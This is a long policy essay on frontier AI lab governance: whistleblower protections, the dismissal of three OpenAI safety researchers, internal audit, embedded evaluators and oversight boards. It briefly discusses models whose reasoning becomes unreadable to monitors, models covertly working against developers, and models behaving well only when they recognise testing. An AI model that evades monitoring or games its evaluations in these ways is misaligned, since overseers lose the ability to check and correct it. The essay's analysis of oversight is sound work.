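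In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the signatories objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct and the dangers that worried the signatories weren't illegal. The signatories asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

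OpenAI has since told former employees that it would not take back their vested shares. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman that year about the alleged use of illegally restrictive confidentiality agreements, according to his office. Grassley later introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting the most serious dangers.

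These changes mostly help people who have left or are willing to leave. An employee who wants to object and keep her job still has to worry about being fired. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation, and that her former colleagues know this.

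### Three dismissals in October 2026

The dismissals of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang are publicly documented in more detail. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to keep AI models' written reasoning, or "chain of thought", open to monitoring. Wang was a co-author.

By the summer of 2026, people at several companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Hindustan Times, reports that Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue such designs, and discussed it with a senior executive and a board member. He said he also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, after OpenAI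 had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He had argued internally that METR might not get enough access, while the company's vice president of research and safety wanted to keep intellectual property from outsiders. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang had signed a public letter in July calling for slower AI development. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it, KJZZ reports.

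On 1 September The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Investigators called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators saw that some of the three had set their Signal messages to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, in separate meetings at the same hour.

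The three say that OpenAI never gave them written reasons and that each was given a different explanation. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, with no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that she had reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake.

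On 8 October they published a letter asking OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, to honour its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside safety groups. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with such groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Financial Express lists the letter's recipients as OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

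OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed with the recommendations and had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its inquiry had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It later used the phrase "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

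### What neither side has shown

OpenAI hasn't publicly said what information the three mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Wang's access to the executive's email was not itself the problem, but OpenAI hasn't explained what the problem was.

Balesni, Korbak and Wang haven't shown that their advocacy caused their dismissal. All three had openly criticised the industry or the company, and Associated Press (2026) quotes Balesni as saying he believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. But OpenAI had tolerated much of this criticism. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company had also approved some of the outside contacts.

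Korbak calls disappearing messages ordinary security practice, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three can't use the deleted messages to show that their chats were innocent, and OpenAI may not be able to use them to prove that the chats contained secrets.

The timing is weak evidence too. The researchers' campaign and the leak inquiry both concerned the design of models whose reasoning people can't read. The employees most worried about such designs were likely to know about them and to discuss them with outside experts, so an honest investigator would have looked at those employees early, as would one who wanted to get rid of critics.

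How OpenAI treated the other employees its investigators questioned would be better evidence. If some of them also used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. If it dismissed others for similar conduct who had no history of criticism, retaliation would look less likely. Balesni himself has raised a third possibility, that this was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

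Even an honest mistake could frighten the people who remain. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published an independent survey of OpenAI's staff. Still, his claim is plausible because employees know that three prominent critics lost their jobs but not what else those critics did.

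The SSC does not appear to have answered the letter publicly by early December. It may have looked into the matter privately, since it can demand information from management. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and the operating company over the attacks by OpenAI's agents. He blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The case could reveal documents about how managers treated warnings from staff, though it isn't about the dismissals and no court has tested its claims.

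### Coxon and Anthropic's reporting channel

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. His departure involved no alleged misconduct. He wrote in a post that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which made his warning more credible because he would not profit from a higher share price.

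Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules. He said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what the race would do later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026, *Scoop*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

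Hubinger's reply suggests that Anthropic tolerates some blunt public disagreement from current employees. But he is a senior researcher, and a newcomer might get less latitude. Korbak's experience is also a reason not to assume that such tolerance will last.

Anthropic had a formal channel for a different kind of complaint. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to escalate reports about the RSO's own conduct to directors. It also ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

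Coxon complained that a company could follow its own policy and still be taking an unacceptable risk. A channel for reporting breaches is little help to someone with this concern. Anthropic made the problem worse in its February 2026 rewrite by dropping its pledge to pause, which removed a rule that staff could have reported it for breaking. The company's rules limit how useful a channel can be, unless staff can also use it to raise disagreements about risk, for example by sending a minority opinion to the board.

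Going public seems to have had some effect. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research. The staff letter and the attack on Hugging Face had already made such endorsements more likely, so his resignation was at most one cause among several. Anthropic also lost an employee who was willing to disagree with it.

### Which disclosures does the law protect?

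SB 53, in force since January 2026, is California's main protection for people who work on frontier AI safety. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk. Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks, so staff can also report a failure to do so as a breach.

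The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out people like Coxon who train models. It protects these employees only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside safety researchers.

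If Larkfield were a large developer in California and its chief executive launched L4 after agreeing that it had crossed the 10 per cent threshold, its head of safety testing would have good protection, because the launch would violate the company's own framework. If the chief executive ruled instead that the break-ins with the stray password didn't count, she would need reasonable cause to believe that he had misapplied the framework, which doesn't specify who classifies models. If they agreed that the true rate was 8 per cent and she still thought this too dangerous for a product with millions of customers, she would have no breach to report. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic, and a general sense that the company accepts too much risk probably wouldn't be enough.

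Much of what Balesni, Korbak and Wang did would also be hard to protect under SB 53. Korbak's conversations with METR don't obviously qualify for protection, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. Balesni's talk with a senior executive might qualify, but a warning about designs that companies could adopt later may be too general to count as a specific danger. The law doesn't protect signing a public letter.

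Other American laws leave similar gaps. Sayidali and colleagues write that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers that aren't illegal, but only when government employees make them. Private-sector workers usually have protection only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of legal violations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies, including Anthropic since its listing, who report fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic employee who thought the company had lied to investors about its safeguards would therefore have firmer protection than one who thought the safeguards were honestly described but too weak.

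### The federal bill

Senator Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report what they reasonably believe is a security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They would not have to show that the danger was illegal or could kill 50 people.

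According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let an employee take the warning to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss. If the company retaliated, she could win her job back and twice the pay she had lost. She would have six years to file a claim. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the American programme for securities-fraud whistleblowers.

Congress has not passed Grassley's bill. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). At the start of December, lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the defence bill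 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If neither route succeeds before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

Passing it would help an employee like Larkfield's head of safety testing in a dispute over an 8 per cent success rate, if she could describe a definite danger. It would help Korbak less, because an outside evaluator isn't among the recipients that LegisLetter lists. It also wouldn't do much for someone who, like Coxon, objects to the speed of the whole industry.

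### Would job protection work?

Without waiting for Congress, a company could give some safety staff *protected tenure*, a fixed term during which it may dismiss them only for serious misconduct. Madison relied on tenure to free judges from the people who appointed them. The term shouldn't be renewable, because an employee who hopes for another one has a reason to please executives in her final year. But tenure wouldn't have settled the October dispute, because OpenAI says the three committed serious misconduct, and somebody would still have had to decide whether they did.

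*Board consent* would give that decision to someone other than the executives. If Larkfield's chief executive needed the safety committee's approval to dismiss the head of safety testing, he would have to explain his reasons to the committee first. A rule limited to the most senior staff might not have protected any of the three OpenAI researchers, so the requirement should also cover anyone who has lodged a formal objection in the past year. The committee's workload would be manageable. If ten members of Larkfield's safety staff object each year and the company would ordinarily dismiss one employee in twenty, the committee would hear one case every two years.

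The committee would need to hear from both the employee and management. Any director involved in the dispute should stand aside. In Balesni's case, that might have included the board member with whom he discussed his proposal. Overlapping boards make this harder, because the directors who approve a dismissal may also have approved the launch the employee opposed.

*Written reasons* are the easiest remedy and would probably have helped most in October. The company would have to state within two working days which rule the employee broke, what she did and when. If a secret document was involved, it could leave out the contents and write only that she sent a named file to a named person on a given date. She could then answer a definite accusation, and the company couldn't easily replace it later with a better one. If the company did change its story, a reviewer would have a reason to investigate,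 though not proof of a pretext.

In an *independent review*, an outsider acceptable to both the safety committee and the staff would read the investigation file and interview everyone involved. The reviewer would mainly ask whether the company would have dismissed an employee with the same record who had never objected to anything. Suppose that 12 Larkfield employees used disappearing messages with outsiders, four of them had opposed recent launches, and the company dismissed three of those four and nobody else. If it had chosen three of the 12 at random, the chance that all three were critics would have been only 1.8 per cent. This wouldn't prove retaliation, because the critics may have sent more sensitive messages than the others, but Larkfield would have to produce evidence that they did.

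Witnesses must also be able to speak in confidence, because if an inquiry identifies them, most of those who come forward will be people who agree with whoever is still in charge. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that staff had no confidential way to share information with the 2024 investigation into Altman's conduct.

Reinstatement may not do much good after a bitter dispute, because colleagues can exclude someone without dismissing her. A reviewer should also be able to order the company to pay her for the shares she lost. If the head of safety testing thought she had a two-in-three chance of recovering her $3 million after a wrongful dismissal, her expected loss from approaching a director would fall from $300,000 to $100,000. She would still risk damage to her career, which would be harder to undo.

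### Protecting secrets and removing poor performers

Companies have good reasons to resist all this. A leaked model design could help a careless competitor catch up, so secrecy is partly a safety measure. Anthropic lets METR's embedded evaluators see a great deal, but tells staff not to discuss model architectures with them. Spying is also a real threat. The Free Press Journal reports that, weeks before the dismissals, a Saudi national was arrested for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions at OpenAI. And a company that finds a real leak can't wait a month for a committee to deliberate before removing the person responsible.

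Larkfield could cut off an employee's access to its systems within minutes and put her on paid leave, with her shares still vesting, until a reviewer ruled. If she costs the company $1.5 million a year, 20 working days of leave would cost about $120,000, a small amount for a company that can spend a billion dollars on a training run. An emergency would justify cutting off her access, but it is a much weaker reason for refusing to put the accusation against her in writing.

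A poorly performing researcher who expects to lose his job could lodge a weak safety objection and claim protection. California's law deals with this by requiring the employee to show first that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway. Bad performance reviews would be strong evidence for the employer if they predated the objection, but suspicious if they began a week after it.

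Trust also matters in a safety job, and no rule can force an executive to confide in someone he dislikes. If Larkfield's chief executive can't dismiss his head of safety testing, he may stop inviting her to meetings, and she could know less each month for the rest of her term. A safety head with tenure therefore also needs the right to see logs and draft reports without asking the chief executive. Even then, a few working relationships will be beyond repair, and the company should be able to end the appointment by paying the safety head in full and letting the safety committee choose a successor.

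Clear rules on outside contacts would prevent some of these disputes. Larkfield could list who may talk to its auditors and what they may discuss, and give those people a messaging system that keeps a record. The security team could then check for leaks without asking to see anyone's personal phone, and a researcher accused of saying too much could show exactly what she had said.

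## Can auditors and outside reviewers stay independent?

An employee who takes a safety concern to an auditor has to trust that the auditor doesn't answer to the managers she is complaining about. Directors who rely on the auditor's report need the same assurance. But internal auditors are paid by the company they examine, and outside reviewers depend on it for access and sometimes for fees. A frontier AI developer can't remove all of these ties, but it can make it harder for any one manager to use them to suppress a finding.

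### The Three Lines Model

Schuett writes that most listed companies divide responsibility for risk according to the *Three Lines Model*. The first line is the operating teams, who make and sell the product and own the risks it creates. The second line is specialists who challenge the operating teams' judgment and help them manage those risks. The third line is internal audit, which tests the work of both groups and reports to the board.

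At Larkfield, the engineers who train L4 and the product manager who wants to sell it are the first line of defense. The head of safety testing and the security team are the second, and nobody does the work of the third, internal audit.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team fit the second line, since they challenge other people's plans. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to place, because he helps approve releases and so partly owns the decisions he checks. An internal auditor at Anthropic would need to examine his approvals as well as the developers' work.

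Schuett distinguishes between two kinds of report that a board needs. A chief risk officer tells directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that estimate. At Larkfield, the chief risk officer might report that L4 breaks into networks 5 per cent of the time, and the head of internal audit might report that this figure leaves out two successful break-ins.

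When Schuett wrote, none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function, judging by public information. Internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance, so even a developer whose internal auditors check its accounts closely could have nobody checking its safety tests.

### What an auditor could find

Schuett gives four reasons why a company's tests of its own models may mislead it. The company may never test for a particular danger. Laboratory results may not predict what the model does elsewhere. The people who built the model often run the tests, and they have reasons to play down bad results. A capable model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

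An auditor could address each of these by comparing the company's list of tests with those of other developers, trying to predict new results from old ones, sitting in on the meetings where staff interpret results, and commissioning experiments on whether the model is pretending. Schuett also wants internal audit to check whether a company follows its safety framework. A pause is so expensive that the people involved have strong reasons to decide that their safeguards are good enough.

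Internal audit could also give worried employees someone to talk to inside the company but outside the management hierarchy, so they wouldn't have to send secrets to an outsider. This might have helped the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 after disputes over outside contacts, provided they trusted the auditors.

Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Fraud auditors can also rely on long-established accounting standards, whereas there is no agreed method yet for auditing a test of dangerous capabilities.

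### How to build the function

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns Schuett's proposal into practical choices, starting with what to audit. A *model-level* audit of L4 would check whether the break-in test measures what the model can really do. A *system-level* audit would check whether monitoring, access controls and protection against theft work in daily use. A *governance-level* audit would check whether the right people made the decisions with the right information.

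Model-level audits require the rarest skills, and their findings go out of date fastest because people keep discovering new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, but they can miss important problems. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it had failed to fix known vulnerabilities.

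An auditor can't check everything, at any level. If three of Larkfield's 60 safety decisions in a year broke its rules, an auditor who examined 20 at random would miss all three 29 per cent of the time. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour a risk-based plan that the board approves. At Larkfield, the auditor might start with the models that came closest to the 10 per cent threshold.

A company may get the most flexibility from an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. Employees can examine secrets without taking them off the premises, but outsiders may doubt that the company can assess itself impartially. An outside firm that supplies the whole audit team may look more independent, but it knows less about the company and may want to sell it other services.

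Timing is more difficult. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days. An annual audit of one release could therefore leave two others unexamined. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which is still too long for a company that plans to launch L4 in eleven days. Automated checks could run continuously, for example by alerting the auditor whenever engineers start using a model without a recorded approval, but someone would have to audit those checks too.

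Access determines how much an auditor can conclude. Organisation charts, minutes and written procedures let her judge whether a control is well designed. To find out whether it works, she needs interviews, incident records and technical evidence such as logs. Wider access makes a leak more likely, so a company might let her read the most sensitive material only in a secure room and for a limited time. If the company withholds something important, she should give the board only "limited" assurance and explain what she couldn't check.

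Internal audit also has to coordinate with outside reviewers. Directors who receive many separate reports can suffer from "assurance fatigue", and everyone may assume somebody else has covered a gap. Schuett recommends that reviewers share information, use the same terms and sometimes submit one integrated report. Common terms would help, but a single report can hide disagreements, so Larkfield could collect each reviewer's conclusions separately and ask the head of audit to list where they differ.

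### An audit of L4's release

Suppose Larkfield hires a head of audit. The chief executive decides that the two break-ins with the stray password don't count, and Larkfield launches L4 on schedule. The audit plan calls for a review of one recent release, and the head of audit chooses L4.

She begins by turning the safety framework into questions. Did Larkfield run the required test? Did the result make L4 high-risk? Who decided, and on what evidence? If L4 was high-risk, did it have the stronger safeguards, and did anyone tell the board's safety committee?

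Next she collects the paperwork. The report on L4 gives a success rate of 5 per cent, below the threshold, and the chief executive has signed the release. If she stopped here, she would conclude that Larkfield had followed its rules.

But the auditor finds three successful break-ins in the logs, and the head of safety testing confirms in an interview that she objected to leaving out two of them. The auditor then checks Larkfield's earlier tests of L2 and L3, where staff had counted break-ins with forgotten passwords as successes. Someone changed the method for L4 after seeing the results, and nobody recorded a reason.

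This discovery lets her report a serious fault without deciding whether finding a password is a dangerous skill. The fault is that Larkfield changed how it counted successes just when the old method would have delayed a launch. She also reports that the chief executive's briefing omitted evidence, that the framework doesn't specify who classifies models, and that engineers used L4 for six weeks without formal approval. She describes the last two as gaps in the rules, not violations, because Larkfield had no written rule on either.

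Managers can correct factual errors and propose remedies, but her report goes to the safety committee whether or not they agree with it. Three months later, she checks whether the remedies are in place for L5. She can't stop a launch herself, so L4 stays on sale unless the committee or the chief executive acts. An internal opposition of the kind described earlier would have argued about L4 before the launch. The auditor finds out whether anyone answered those objections honestly.

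### Friction, capture and scarce skills

Schuett acknowledges that audits slow people down and that researchers may resent them. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and he thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months to that. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A rushed launch can be expensive, as that example shows, but an internal auditor who checks risk controls might not have caught Bard's mistakes.

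Senior managers can also influence auditors informally, even when the auditors formally report directly to the board. They might delay an auditor's promotion, hint that a finding is disloyal, or keep her so busy with trivial reviews that she never gets to the important ones. Larkfield's safety committee could protect the head of audit as it would the head of the standing opposition, by controlling her appointment and budget. It could also meet her without executives present.

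The third limitation is that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Many of the best candidates will already work on the company's safety team, but Gomez and colleagues warn against letting people audit controls they recently helped design. If 30 people at Larkfield understand its break-in tests and 24 of them worked on those tests in the past year, a one-year cooling-off period leaves six candidates.

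### Embedded evaluators

Schuett recommends complementing internal audit with outside reviewers because managers have less power over them. Their usual weakness is too little access. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and later visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

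METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Three people would each have had to read nearly 3,900 a day to get through them all in six days. The investigators instead relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and Greenblatt later complained that this analysis often left out key details or was wrong. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but this account of the inquiry's limits matches what the investigators wrote.

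*Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's, are meant to see more. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would have them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about them, talk directly to staff and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. An evaluator with this access at Larkfield could have learned about the stray password on the day of the test.

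### Accenture's fees and METR's refusal of them

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other companies adopt AI, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on its Claude models. A harsh safety report on Claude could make it harder for Accenture to sell its Claude services.

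On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about this kind of conflict. They wanted evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. At a minimum, they wrote, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have significant other business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. Accenture appears not to meet the condition about other business.

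A contract can also satisfy the rule about payment by offering the same fee for good and bad findings, but the evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is critical. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although it admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

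Some features of Anthropic's deal with Accenture favor independence. It isn't exclusive, and Anthropic planned to name more evaluators, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture also expects to evaluate other developers, and it could lose that work if it became known for going easy on Anthropic. That risk only helps keep Accenture independent if outsiders can tell when it has gone easy.

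METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. It followed that policy when it investigated OpenAI, and it would have used its own funds for the work it was discussing with Anthropic in September. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Refusing fees removes METR's financial reason to please Anthropic, but METR still depends on the company's cooperation because Anthropic can decide not to invite it back. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. The summary covered whether the model could speed up AI research, but not whether it reliably followed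 people's intentions.

METR's policy seems better than Accenture's arrangement for judging whether a model is safe, because it removes the most obvious motive for leniency, though Accenture can probably supply more people. A developer could use a large paid firm for routine checks of its controls and leave the most contentious judgments to reviewers who take no money from the developer.

### What OpenAI agreed to

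OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed up four outside groups. The table summarises their work.

| Assessor | What it examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but only within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is under discussion |
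| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

These terms give assessors much less access than employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people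 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The approval rule is especially damaging because the most useful witness may be someone the company hasn't thought of or would prefer to avoid. A worried employee may never start a conversation if they know OpenAI will hear about it. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more.

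Apollo's publication rights are stronger. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement.

One condition is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose Larkfield had the same terms, and an engineer told Apollo that L4 had used a stray password. If Larkfield refused to confirm this and wouldn't release the logs, Apollo could report that the company had declined to confirm something and that Apollo's conclusions were weaker as a result. Readers would know that some information was missing, but not that it concerned a password or that it would have tripled the success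 rate.

Some of these limits have good reasons behind them. Unrestricted access to Slack would expose trade secrets and employees' private affairs, and an assessor could repeat a rumour as fact. Larkfield could deal with these risks without letting managers choose the witnesses. Assessors could search messages in a secure room, and the company's safety committee could settle disputes over what they may publish.

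thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and considers the assessors credible, but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was one of the main purposes of embedded evaluation as Anthropic described it. It is also the job Schuett would give to internal audit. OpenAI could therefore have four groups of outside experts studying its models and still have no one who asks whether a release complied with its framework.

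### What governments ask for

OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These three elements could form a sensible system if the auditor tested the controls and reported to the committee.

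The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it morally binding. Companies can also interpret it differently. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described its commitment as agreeing to independent assessments of its safety controls. That description might fit an auditor with six weeks and a narrow assignment or one with permanent access to everything. thezvi finds it plausible that OpenAI has met the accord's terms, but notes that the company's announcement didn't mention Altman's more demanding promise.

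Gomez and colleagues explain that companies signing Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report the findings of their risk-management checks to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose whether employees or outsiders do the checking.

### Boards whose decisions bind the company

Auditors and evaluators can only report what they find. A company could instead set up an ethics board and agree to obey it on certain questions. The company would have to decide which questions those are, whether the board is legally separate, who chooses its members, and how to pay for it.

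Boards without binding powers have a poor record when a company doesn't want their advice. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Choosing members carelessly can end a board even sooner. Google closed its outside advisory council on AI in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests over its membership.

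Meta's Oversight Board, the most prominent board with binding powers, decides whether particular posts should stay on Meta's platforms. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that runs the board. Meta picked the trustees, so the board isn't fully separate from it, but Meta's managers can't simply cut the budget after a decision they dislike.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, recommend a body like Meta's Oversight Board for AI companies. Both sit on the board, so they have a reason to think well of it. They report that it has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

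These figures show that a large company will submit to an outside body for years. They are weaker evidence that it would comply when doing so is expensive. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas delaying a new model by ten weeks could cost an AI company a great deal. The board's recommendations on broader policy could cost Meta more, but they aren't binding. The 75 per cent figure also counts partial adoption, and a board that wants a high score can recommend things the company was already willing to do.

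Yoshino and Lemos propose conditions that would make such a body harder to control. It should have funding that the company can't withdraw, and its members should serve fixed terms and be removable only for good cause. The body should publish its reasons, and the company should have to respond publicly to the body's advice and obey its binding decisions. They criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because its governing agreement isn't public and its trustees serve only one-year terms.

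The Oversight Board's method would suit part of the L4 dispute well. Deciding whether a break-in with a stray password counts towards Larkfield's threshold means applying a written standard to a particular case, as does deciding whether a post breaks Meta's rules. An outside board could rule on the classification and publish its reasons, and Larkfield would then have to treat L5 the same way. The chief executive would still decide whether to launch a model that the board had classified as safe enough to sell. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post months later, but a launched model may do harm that nobody can undo, so Larkfield would also have to agree not to launch L4 until the board had ruled.

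## What do banking, spaceflight and aviation show about internal checks?

Banks, NASA and aircraft manufacturers employed people to challenge risky decisions long before AI companies did. Those people worked alongside colleagues who had profits to make or schedules to keep. Economists and official investigators have examined what happened when these checks failed.

### The chief risk officer

A bank's chief risk officer (CRO) oversees risk across the whole business. Traders and loan managers see mainly their own part of it, and their bonuses may grow with risks whose losses appear years later. The CRO has to add up the risks from every part and persuade people to take less risk. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some banks failed to add up their risks properly. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, observed as chairman of the Federal Reserve that senior managers at some firms hadn't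 realised how much they stood to lose on American subprime mortgages.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, asked whether banks with powerful risk managers fared better in the financial crisis. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each company and year, they recorded whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive officer, whether he was among the five highest-paid executives, and how his pay compared with the chief executive's. They also recorded whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience, and whether the committee met more often than average. They combined these six measures into one index, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation among them as possible.

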